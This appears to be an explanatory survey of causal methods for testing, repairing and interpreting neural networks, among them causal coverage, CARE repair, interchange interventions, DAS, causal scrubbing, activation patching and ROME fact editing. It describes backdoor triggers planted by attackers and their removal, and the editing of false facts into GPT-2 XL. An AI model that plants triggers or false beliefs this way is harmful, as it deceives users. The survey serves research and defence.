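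The inference relies on tests of statistical independence. Two neurons are independent if the activation of one does not help to predict the activation of the other. Dependence alone does not justify an arrow from neuron A to neuron C, because the two will usually be dependent even if A influences C only through a third neuron, B. An analyst can detect this by comparing only runs in which B has the same value. If A no longer helps to predict C among those runs, the analyst removes the arrow. Causal discovery software, which infers causal graphs from data, makes many such comparisons, and Ji's published code for CC uses a general-purpose library of this kind. In a network, the order of the layers determines the direction of each arrow.

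CC scores a test suite by comparing the graph inferred from the suite with a reference graph and examining which causal links the tests can falsify. Ji and colleagues describe the score as the extent to which a suite supplies new causal relations. A tester using CC therefore values a new input for the evidence it adds about relations between neurons, and an input that only activates another neuron may add none.

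Ji and colleagues tried the criterion on varied real-world inputs, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training, so that a trigger, such as a small sticker in a picture, makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer. They report that CC outperformed earlier criteria in various settings with moderate overhead. Guo and colleagues list measurements of how coverage changed when a suite gained error-revealing inputs, more varied images or more classes, how the choice of layers affected coverage, and how much time and memory it took to compute. These experiments show that CC responds to differences between test suites. Kim and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a score that rises when a suite gains adversarial examples may not help a tester find natural errors. None of the listed measurements compares an inferred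 arrow with the result of intervening on the neurons it joins.

Such a comparison matters because several causal accounts can fit the same recordings, as with the small network in which M always equalled 2X. If two neurons have the same activation on every input, no independence test can show which of them a later neuron depends on. Exact copies are rare, but a tester needs very many inputs to separate neurons with nearly equal activations.

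Inferring causal relations from data makes sense where interventions are difficult or impossible, as in the study of the human brain, but intervening in a neural network is easy. A tester can even read the immediate effect between neighbouring layers from the weights. If a neuron's activation rises by 1 and its connection to the next neuron has a weight of 0.3, the next neuron's sum rises by 0.3. Giamattei (2024), reviewing causal reasoning in software quality, describes Pearl's ladder of causation, whose lowest rung is association. Recognising patterns in data reaches only that rung. Causal discovery aims to go beyond association by adding assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounders, but intervening would make many of these assumptions unnecessary.

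The inferred graph contains information that the wiring diagram lacks. If a neuron has a strong connection to the next layer but stays at zero on every test input, the recordings show no relation between it and that layer. This is wrong as a description of the network but accurately reflects that the tests never exercised the connection. CC's arrows are therefore defensible as a record of which dependencies a test suite has exercised, but calling them causal claims about the network requires a further check.

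*Neuron Dependency Graphs* gives an example of such a check. The method also starts with recordings and extracts approximate rules from them, such as "if this neuron is active, that one is active too". The rules extracted from training data held up well on test data. The researchers then intervened in both the network and the graph of rules, and found that the graph responded in the same way as the network.

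### Repairing a network at the neurons that cause a fault

After tests expose a fault, engineers must change the network's weights to remove it. Ordinary retraining may change all of them. CARE (causality-based repair), a method from 2022, changes only the weights of neurons with a large causal effect on the fault. The engineer first expresses the fault as a number, such as the share of inputs on which the network breaks a safety rule. For each hidden neuron, CARE then estimates how this number would change, on average, if the neuron took particular values.

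Suppose a network breaks the rule on 12 percent of inputs. If setting one neuron low reduces the share to 3 percent and setting it high increases the share to 30 percent, that neuron is a good candidate for repair. If the share stays near 12 percent whatever another neuron's value, CARE leaves that neuron's weights alone. After ranking the neurons, CARE searches for new weights for the highest-ranked ones to reduce the fault while keeping the network accurate on its ordinary task.

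CARE's developers tested it on networks with backdoors, safety violations and unfairness. In the backdoored networks, the attacker's trigger worked more than 98 percent of the time before repair and less than 1 percent afterward. Repair also brought the rate of safety violations below 1 percent. Fairness improved by 61.91 percent on average, but this figure does not measure how unfair any network still was. The repaired networks kept their accuracy, which the developers credited to how CARE identifies the neurons responsible for a fault.

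Accuracy is a coarse measure of side effects, however. If a repair spoils the answers for a group of users who make up 0.5 percent of the test set, that damage lowers overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A successful repair also does not prove that the ranking found the fault's cause. A search with enough freedom might remove the same fault by adjusting other neurons, so a successful repair supports the ranking only if the ranking works better than other ways of choosing the same number of neurons. Researchers who edited facts in language models later faced the same problem.

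Ranking neurons one at a time can also miss interactions like the one between the drug and the protein it activates. If a fault occurs only when two neurons are active together, and few test inputs activate both, both neurons may rank low even if the fault is serious.

The computation required also grows quickly with network size. Trying ten values for each neuron on 1,000 inputs takes 10,000 runs per neuron. A network of 300 neurons therefore needs 3 million runs and a network of a million needs 10 billion, though each run can start from the changed layer. In *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, Vares and Johnson (2025) see promise in causal methods for correcting unfairness, backdoors and weakness against adversarial inputs, and discuss scale, the amount of computation and generalisation to new settings as obstacles.

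Interventions on weights can also help explain a single mistake. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, 2024) presents a method for image classifiers that intervenes on weights or filters, follows the effects along paths through the network, and builds a causal graph of the parts that led to a prediction. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across an image to detect a pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur. Unlike replacing an activation, which changes only the result of a computation on one input, changing a filter changes the computation itself.

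In one example, ResNet18, a widely used classifier, labelled a photograph of a white wolf as a malamute, a breed of sled dog. The causal graph traced the error to two visual features, corresponding to a malamute's head and body. According to *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, other explanation methods failed on this image or highlighted noisy features. The explanation would help an engineer decide which training images to add. But a person would expect to see a head and body highlighted, and the saliency maps that barely changed when the weights were randomised had also looked plausible. A firmer test would suppress the two features and check whether the network then outputs "white wolf" for this photograph and for other wolves that it misclassifies.

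### How far the methods reach beyond small image classifiers

Guo and colleagues collected 89 studies of coverage-guided testing published between October 2017 and April 2025. Publications dipped in 2021, when doubts about the criteria were growing, and recovered from 2022. Of the internal criteria for standard feedforward networks, only 4.2 percent concern connections between neurons, the category that includes CC. Criteria that follow paths through several layers, including those modelled on MC/DC, make up 35.4 percent.

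Most experiments used small networks and small pictures. Of the 89 studies, 64 used MNIST (handwritten digits) and 48 used CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes). Only 25 used ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. The most common network, used in 50 studies, was LeNet, a 1990s design for reading digits. The survey lists only one criterion made for transformers. It measures which ranges of values the tests reach in the attention layers, and leaves out words and attention links that matter little.

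Guo and colleagues consider it unsettled how much coverage helps find errors, even in image classifiers. They cite comparisons in which tools that follow gradients directly towards errors found more errors than coverage-guided tools. Retraining a network on the failures found by one kind of tool did not remove those found by the other, so neither kind revealed all of the network's faults.

Generated text is also hard to test, because a tester often cannot tell whether an answer is right by comparing it with a label. Few of the surveyed studies attempted it. Ji's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems*, extends causal analysis to language models that write code. Its method systematically rephrases prompts and measures how the properties of the generated code change, so it intervenes on the input, not the model's neurons. The release audits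 of 2025 and 2026 brought experiments on the internal values of large language models into quality checks.

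## 2021 to 2026: testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm

An engineer who finds that a neuron has a large effect on a fault knows where to intervene, but not what the neuron contributes. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and zeroing one group of neurons changes its answer by 7 on average. The group might hold the first number, the sum of the first two, or a correction to the total. To test these possibilities, a researcher can write down an algorithm the network might follow, including its intermediate results. The researcher can then predict how changing each intermediate result should affect the output, and check each prediction by changing the corresponding neurons in the network.

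Testing such a prediction could show how the chatbot in the first section decides to refuse. If it first computes whether a request is harmful, copying that result from its run on a harmful request into its run on a harmless one should produce a refusal, even if neither request mentions a demographic group. If it relies on the mention of a group instead, the same copying should not change its response.

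### Two maps between a network and an algorithm

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) based its test on an existing mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. Here the simple model is the proposed algorithm. It is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables correspond to parts of the network and respond to interventions in the same way as those parts.

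Two maps define the correspondence. The state map, τ, translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The intervention map, ω, translates a change inside the network into a change in the algorithm. If eight neurons jointly hold the sum of the first two numbers, τ might turn their activations into the single number 9. The map ω would then turn "give these neurons the activations they have when the sum is 9" into "set the sum to 9".

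Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the condition for an exact match as

τ(state of the network after intervention I) = state of the algorithm after intervention ω(I),

for every intervention I that ω covers. A researcher can intervene in the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and both routes must lead to the same values. Many interventions have no counterpart in the algorithm, such as zeroing three of the eight neurons, and ω leaves those out. In a constructive abstraction, the version that the 2021 study used, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. No neuron belongs to two groups, and some may belong to none.

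Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate match. It requires a measure of how similar two results are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the similarities, such as their average. An average can hide a rare but serious mismatch, so for a safety claim a tester may prefer to use the lowest similarity.

### Swapping an intermediate result

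Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. The researcher suspects that a group of neurons, L, holds S. An interchange intervention is activation patching in which the researcher uses the algorithm to predict the patched network's output. The network processes one input, called the base, while the researcher replaces L's activations with those from another input, called the source.

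In the 2021 study's example, the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). S is 3 on the base, where the algorithm outputs 6, and 9 on the source. If S is changed to 9 while z stays at 3, the algorithm outputs 12. To test the network, the researcher runs it on (1, 2, 3), replaces L's activations with those from a run on (4, 5, 6), and checks whether it outputs 12.

However, this swap is a weak test because each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so the output would be 12 whichever two numbers L added. A source of (4, 6, 9) would give a different output for each pair.

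| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |

All three algorithms give the right answer on every ordinary input, so no test set could distinguish them. A swap can, if the researcher chooses a pair of inputs for which the algorithms predict different results. With single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so researchers can test every pair. With sentences, there are too many pairs to test, so researchers have to sample them.

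Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) traces the score to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). The 2021 paper also trains a network to follow a chosen algorithm, whereas the usual procedure is to look for an algorithm in a network that has already been trained.

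The score is hard to interpret without knowing which swaps were used. If the proposed algorithm predicts that 70 percent of the swaps will leave the output unchanged, a part with no influence on the output can score 70 percent. The score therefore depends on the intervention distribution, as the estimands in the first section do. A score from sampled swaps also needs a confidence interval, which Asiaee provides.

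In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that classify pairs of sentences with several quantifiers and negations, such as "every" and "not". The networks had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT classified 88.5 percent of the test pairs correctly, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence, 46.3 percent. The dataset's creators had generated the correct answers with an algorithm that first works out how matching phrases relate, for example that every angry baker is a baker, and then combines these relations. Geiger and colleagues tested whether the networks followed the same algorithm.

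For each kind of phrase and each candidate location, the researchers took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network had classified correctly and ran all million swaps between them. They looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer and at least one swap changed the answer. BERT had a sizeable set for almost every kind of phrase, but the LSTM's sets were much smaller. Probes could read the relation between the sentences' objects at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. The results support the algorithm only for the examples in each set, which the researchers selected after seeing the results of the swaps.

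### When a variable is spread across neurons

Copying whole neurons works only if the variable is stored in neurons that store no other variable. Suppose a network stores two numbers, a and b, in two neurons, with a + b in the first and a − b in the second. The activations are 3 and −1 on a base input with a = 1 and b = 2, and 12 and −2 on a source input with a = 5 and b = 7. If a researcher copies only the first neuron's activation from the source to the base, the activations become 12 and −1, which correspond to a = 5.5 and b = 6.5, values that neither input had.

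To change a alone, the researcher has to set both neurons to new values, 7 and 3, which correspond to a = 5 and b = 2. In a graph with one axis per neuron, a lies along a diagonal. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a and b each their own axis.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from 2023, learns a suitable rotation:

1. The researcher chooses a location, such as one layer at one token, and the number of directions to swap.
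2. A rotation matrix re-expresses the base and source activations along new axes, without losing any information.
3. The researcher copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its computation.
4. Training adjusts the rotation to make the algorithm's predicted output more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. The researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

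In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) applied DAS to Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with more than 2 billion weights. Each prompt stated an object's colour, asked for that colour, and offered four colours, each with an answer symbol. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right colour, then looks up the symbol at that position. Swaps can separate these two steps when the source and base prompts use different symbols. If the right colour is second in the source prompt, copying the position should make the model give the base prompt's second symbol, while copying the answer symbol should make it give the source prompt's second symbol.

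The table gives average accuracies over five runs.

| Method | Position | Answer symbol | Average | Running time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS in every layer | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 510 |
| DAS in layers chosen by PLOT | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 25 |
| PLOT alone, along principal components | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 68 |
| Learned mask over principal components | 0.770 | 0.944 | 0.857 | 15 |

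Chang and colleagues list locations for only one run. In that run, DAS found the position in layer 17, using 32 of the 2,304 available directions, and the answer symbol in layer 20, using 512. This order fits the algorithm, which needs the position first. About one swap in ten still failed, so the algorithm does not fully describe how the model answers.

The full search takes more than eight hours because DAS needs a separate rotation for each layer and each number of directions. PLOT first narrows down the locations. Over many pairs of inputs, it records how swapping each variable changes the algorithm's output and how swapping each candidate location changes the network's output. Then it uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections with the smallest total mismatch, to pair each variable with the locations whose swaps have similar effects. It can match whole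 layers first and then search for smaller parts within the best layer.

With this guidance, DAS ran about 20 times faster and lost 2 percentage points of accuracy. On a small network that adds four-digit binary numbers, guided and full DAS both had an accuracy of 0.991, and guidance cut the running time from 54.7 to 15.2 seconds. PLOT can also choose what to swap without learning a rotation, by using principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. On the colour questions, a learned mask, which selects components to swap, was almost as accurate as this method and took less than a quarter of the time.

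### Causal scrubbing

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing, another way to test a whole hypothesis. It replaces values inside the network in ways that should not affect performance if the hypothesis is right, then measures how much of the performance remains. An interchange intervention, by contrast, usually inserts a value that should change the output in a particular way.

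Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that one part of the addition network depends only on x + y, that another depends only on z, and that the output depends only on these two parts. For the input (1, 2, 3), causal scrubbing can replace the first part's activation with one from any input whose first two numbers add to 3, such as (0, 3, 8). It can replace the second part's activation with one from any input that ends in 3, such as (7, 5, 3). For parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, it uses activations from random inputs. The procedure works backwards from the output and repeats this resampling at each earlier step in the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6.

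Researchers usually report how much of the network's loss, its average penalty for bad predictions, the scrubbed version recovers:

recovered share = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss).

The baseline is the loss when the network's outputs are unrelated to its inputs. With a baseline of 10, an original loss of 2 and a scrubbed loss of 4, the recovered share is (10 − 4)/(10 − 2), or 75 percent.

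Causal scrubbing replaces many parts of the network at once, including those the hypothesis leaves out, so it can expose an omission that swapping one named part would miss. But a vague hypothesis passes easily. If a researcher claims that every part depends on the entire input, each part's activation can only be replaced with itself, so nothing changes and the score is perfect. A high score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis permits many different replacements. Asiaee notes that causal scrubbing can count as either a test of a simplified model or a measurement of what selected components do, depending on the score a study reports.

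### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis fails

An accuracy of 78 percent could mean that an algorithm describes the network approximately on every input, or perfectly on some inputs and badly on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell which in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, find a candidate location with DAS or ordinary patching, and swap activations there between every pair of inputs in both directions. They then search for large groups of inputs in which at least 98 percent of pairs give the predicted outputs both ways, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. The search for groups resembles the one in the 2021 BERT study, but the classifier lets a tester apply the result to inputs outside the original sample.

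They first tried it on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to compute

o₅ = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃,

where o₁, o₂ and o₃ are true or false with equal probability. The model was right 99.7 percent of the time. DAS found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, o₅, with an accuracy of about 0.78. When Li and colleagues grouped the inputs, they found that "o₁ and o₂" was false throughout one group and true throughout the other. In the first group the final answer always equals o₃, so a location that holds only o₃ appears to hold the answer.

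A calculation supports this explanation. If the location holds only o₃ and the three inputs are independent, a swap gives the wrong result only when o₃ is false in the source and "o₁ and o₂" differs between the two inputs. The first condition has probability 1/2 and the second has probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, so the swap fails with probability 3/16. The expected accuracy is therefore about 81 percent, close to the measured figure.

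A low score led Li and colleagues to add "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeat the procedure, which then separated out o₁. They concluded that the model computes (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, not the logically equivalent (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃).

In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answered a question about one of them. In the proposed algorithm, the model uses the statement's position in the list to find the answer. Only 24 percent of input pairs gave the predicted outputs in both directions. The algorithm worked well when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last one, and poorly for the six in between. Grouping revealed this pattern automatically, while earlier researchers had found it by inspecting each position.

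One classifier used only the position, and accuracy on the inputs it selected was 90 percent. Another used features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Accuracy on the inputs this second classifier selected was 98 percent. A tester could use such a classifier to check whether an explanation applies to a new input before relying on it.

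The third experiment shows how grouping examples can mislead. Li and colleagues looked for the part of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city. Accuracy on new examples was 14.3 percent overall, but about 98 percent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. They concluded that the part distinguishes a few major languages without representing language in general. However, a swap between two English-speaking cities should not change the language, so a part with no effect on the answer would also score well. Accuracy within a single-language group is therefore weak evidence that the part represents language at all. The 2021 study guarded against this by requiring at least one swap in each set to change the answer.

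### Whether the scores detect wrong explanations

A score is useful for quality assurance only if it is lower when an explanation is wrong. This is hard to check with trained networks because nobody knows the right explanation. Méloux and colleagues therefore assembled ten systems with well-understood explanations. The systems include a gas of simulated particles that follows the ideal gas law, a predator–prey simulation, a transistor circuit, the MOS 6502 processor, and a transformer whose weights a compiler set to carry out a known sorting program. They prepared wrong explanations for each system, then compared more than thirty scores.

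Scores that compare ordinary outputs, information content or sensitivity to inputs did not reliably separate right from wrong explanations. Scores based on causal abstraction did best, but their results varied. In six further experiments, the wrong explanation either fitted ordinary observations as well as the right one or failed only under particular interventions. Méloux and colleagues ran each comparison 100 times and tested whether the scores differed. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the six wrong explanations.

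One reason is that the accuracy score compares only final outputs, so errors in intermediate variables can escape it. Another is that it leaves alone the parts of the network that the explanation doesn't mention. Suppose the addition network has two extra neurons, E₁ and E₂, which both copy x, and that its output is

S + z + E₁ − E₂.

The extra neurons, E₁ and E₂, cancel out on every input, and they still cancel when a researcher swaps S or z. The explanation that mentions only S and z therefore gets a perfect score, even though the output also depends on E₁ and E₂. Changing E₁ alone would reveal this dependence.

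Méloux and colleagues propose a new score, causal abstraction error, which measures the average mismatch between the system and its explanation. Its interventions may change several variables at a time, and some add noise to parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The score detected all six wrong explanations, but only four without the noise. In one experiment, however, the noise also raised the error of the correct explanation, which made the wrong one harder to pick out.

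For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a right explanation from a wrong one, but detecting rare errors takes many more. In the sorting transformer, the wrong explanation failed only when the first item was the smallest, which has a 1 in n chance of happening in a list of n items, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to n. By the same reasoning, if an explanation fails on one input in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 randomly sampled interventions for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, regardless of the network's size.

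The benchmark's designers knew the correct map between each system and its explanation. Researchers testing a trained network have to search for that map, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not rule out a map contrived to pass the test.

### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that contrived maps are almost always available. DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible map from a layer's activations to a new set of coordinates. They showed that any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network, for swaps between values that real inputs produce, if five assumptions hold:

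- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some activation leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Such a map exists even if the addition network computes y + z first. Each layer's activation still identifies the input that produced it, so a large enough table could list x + y for every activation. A flexible map can act as this table and put x + y in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map converts the altered coordinates back into an activation, and it can return one that makes the network produce the predicted output. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

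The second and third assumptions can fail, although Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second if one ignores rounding in computer arithmetic. The theorem also proves only that a map exists, not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. The researchers therefore tried to learn such maps in practice.

One task was to decide whether the objects in two pairs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network, which suggested that the intermediate results were easiest to find in earlier layers. Accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, so it no longer indicated where those results were. The most complex map reached more than 80 percent accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

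Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the recipient. Only the larger models they tested, with 160 and 410 million weights, learn this task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialised models of every size. These models do not solve the task, so the problem extends beyond the networks that the theorem covers. With a complex map, the algorithm also fitted the largest model nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to master the task around step 3,000.

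Sutter and colleagues respond that researchers must restrict the maps, and that the right restriction depends on the case. They suggest linear maps when there is reason to think that a network stores a variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem that research on probes has not settled either. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, which is some evidence in their favour. But the maps were sometimes more accurate than the model on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself. Linear swaps can also mislead in other ways, and several algorithms may fit the same network even under a sensible restriction.

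Méloux and colleagues add that it helps to give each variable a separate group of neurons, disturb the parts that an explanation leaves out, and change several variables at once, though none of these measures rules out a contrived map. A tester can also fit the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights, adapting a check that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps. If the accuracy stays high, it is weak evidence of what the trained network has learned.

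The choice of test inputs also matters. Sutter and colleagues found that the non-linear maps worked on new sentences when the names had been used in fitting, but accuracy was low when the names were new. An ordinary held-out test, with new sentences but the same names, would not have revealed that the maps had failed to learn a general rule.

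## 2022 to 2024: locating behaviour by swapping activations

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm that a researcher has already proposed. Often nobody has an algorithm to propose, and the researcher first needs to find which parts of the network matter. Repeating activation patching for every component and comparing the effects can help find them. The best-known results from this method were published in 2022 and 2023 and used GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have at most 6 billion weights and are small by the standards of 2026.

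### The procedure and its score

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use this example to describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose a clean prompt, here the one about the Eiffel Tower, and a corrupted prompt of the same length with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
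2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one. The model recomputes everything that comes after it.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Paris", then repeat the fourth step for every other component.

The output score is often the logit difference (LD), here logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). Its size varies between prompts, so researchers divide the change by the largest change they would expect:

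recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

In an invented example, the logit difference is 5 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a gap of 8. If copying one head's activation raises the difference from −3 to 1, the recovery is 4/8, or 50 percent. If copying another head's activation raises it to −1, the recovery is 25 percent. "Rome" still has the higher logit in that case, so a tester who only counted correct answers would miss this head's contribution. A third head might lower the difference to −4, a recovery of −12.5 percent, so its clean activation works against the right answer. Recovery can also exceed 100 percent.

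### What restoring and removing an activation show

The steps above copy a clean activation into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. The reverse, called noising, copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. The two can give different results, for the same reason that adding and undoing M's change had different effects in the first section's worked example. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference using two components, A and B, that feed a third, C.

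| How C works | Restore A in the corrupted run | Remove A from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B still works |

A successful restoration shows that an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, given what the two prompts have in common. A successful removal shows that the activation is necessary, given the replacement value and what the other components do. Neither result implies the other. If a tester makes a chatbot refuse by restoring one activation, other activations may still cause a refusal after that one is deleted.

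Restoring one component can also bring back a behaviour while bypassing most of the others involved. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". When the prompt is replaced with random words, restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to bring back "Prize", because that activation already reflects the information the head copied. Restoring the head alone fails because the neuron still receives no information about "Peace". Removing either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. To check a complete circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend corrupting everything outside it and seeing whether the behaviour survives.

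### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used restoration to find where a model recalls facts. Their version, causal tracing, corrupts the input with random noise instead of using a second prompt. In a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added the noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, enough to stop the model from giving the right answer in most cases. They then restored activations at one token and layer at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

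Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoration also had strong effects near the output, as expected, but this second site was much earlier in the computation. MLPs accounted for most of the effect there, with a peak of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. For these two figures, they restored a window of neighbouring layers together, because single layers had little effect.

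Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream while holding the later MLPs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, which suggests that these layers affect the answer through the MLPs above them. Holding the attention layers at their corrupted values had no similar effect. They proposed that the middle MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

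If the facts are stored in those MLPs, changing their weights should change the facts. Meng and colleagues' editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one of an MLP's weight matrices, W, as a memory. Given a list of numbers k that identifies a subject (the key), it returns a list v that holds information about the subject (the value), so Wk = v. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps. It averages the MLP's inner activations at the end of "Space Needle" over several short texts to obtain the key, k\*. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing it takes the Space Needle to be. Finally, it changes the matrix to

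Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ,

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the gap between the new value and the old one. The new matrix returns exactly v\* for k\* and disturbs other memories as little as possible. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, a key at right angles to k\* still returns its old value.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After the edit, the model preferred the false answer to the true one for nearly every edited prompt and for 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the model preferred the true answer in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. However, human judges found the edited model's text less fluent than text from a model altered by a form of retraining. Edits were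 also one-directional, so changing how the model completed "The Space Needle is in" did not change how it completed "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

Meng and colleagues tried editing the model at different locations. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to the site that tracing had found. They took this agreement as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

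### Traced locations did not predict where edits worked

The agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, edited the fact with ROME at each layer, and scored how close the edit brought the false answer's probability to 1.

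If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should succeed more at layers with large tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in edit success the choice of layer and the tracing effect could each explain.

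| Information used | Variation in edit success explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6 |
| Choice of layer | 94.7 |
| Both | 94.8 |

One reason for these figures is that ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary retraining of one or five layers, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. That left much more variation unexplained, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noised subject, a task with little practical use that closely resembles tracing itself.

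Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. On this view, tracing shows where a run carries information about the fact, but editing another layer may change the answer more effectively. They do not conclude that tracing is useless, since it had correctly identified the last subject token as a good place to edit. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the related point that activation patching shows where information begins to affect the output during a run, which may not be where the weights that produced that information are.

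A successful edit also does not show where a behaviour is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to represent truthfulness. Adding a simple correction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads usually had little effect. But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as retraining that was not limited to particular heads. Editing a single head was also enough for 5 of the 24 heads they picked at random. CARE, the method for repairing faulty networks, has the same problem, because a successful repair does not show that it found the source of the fault.

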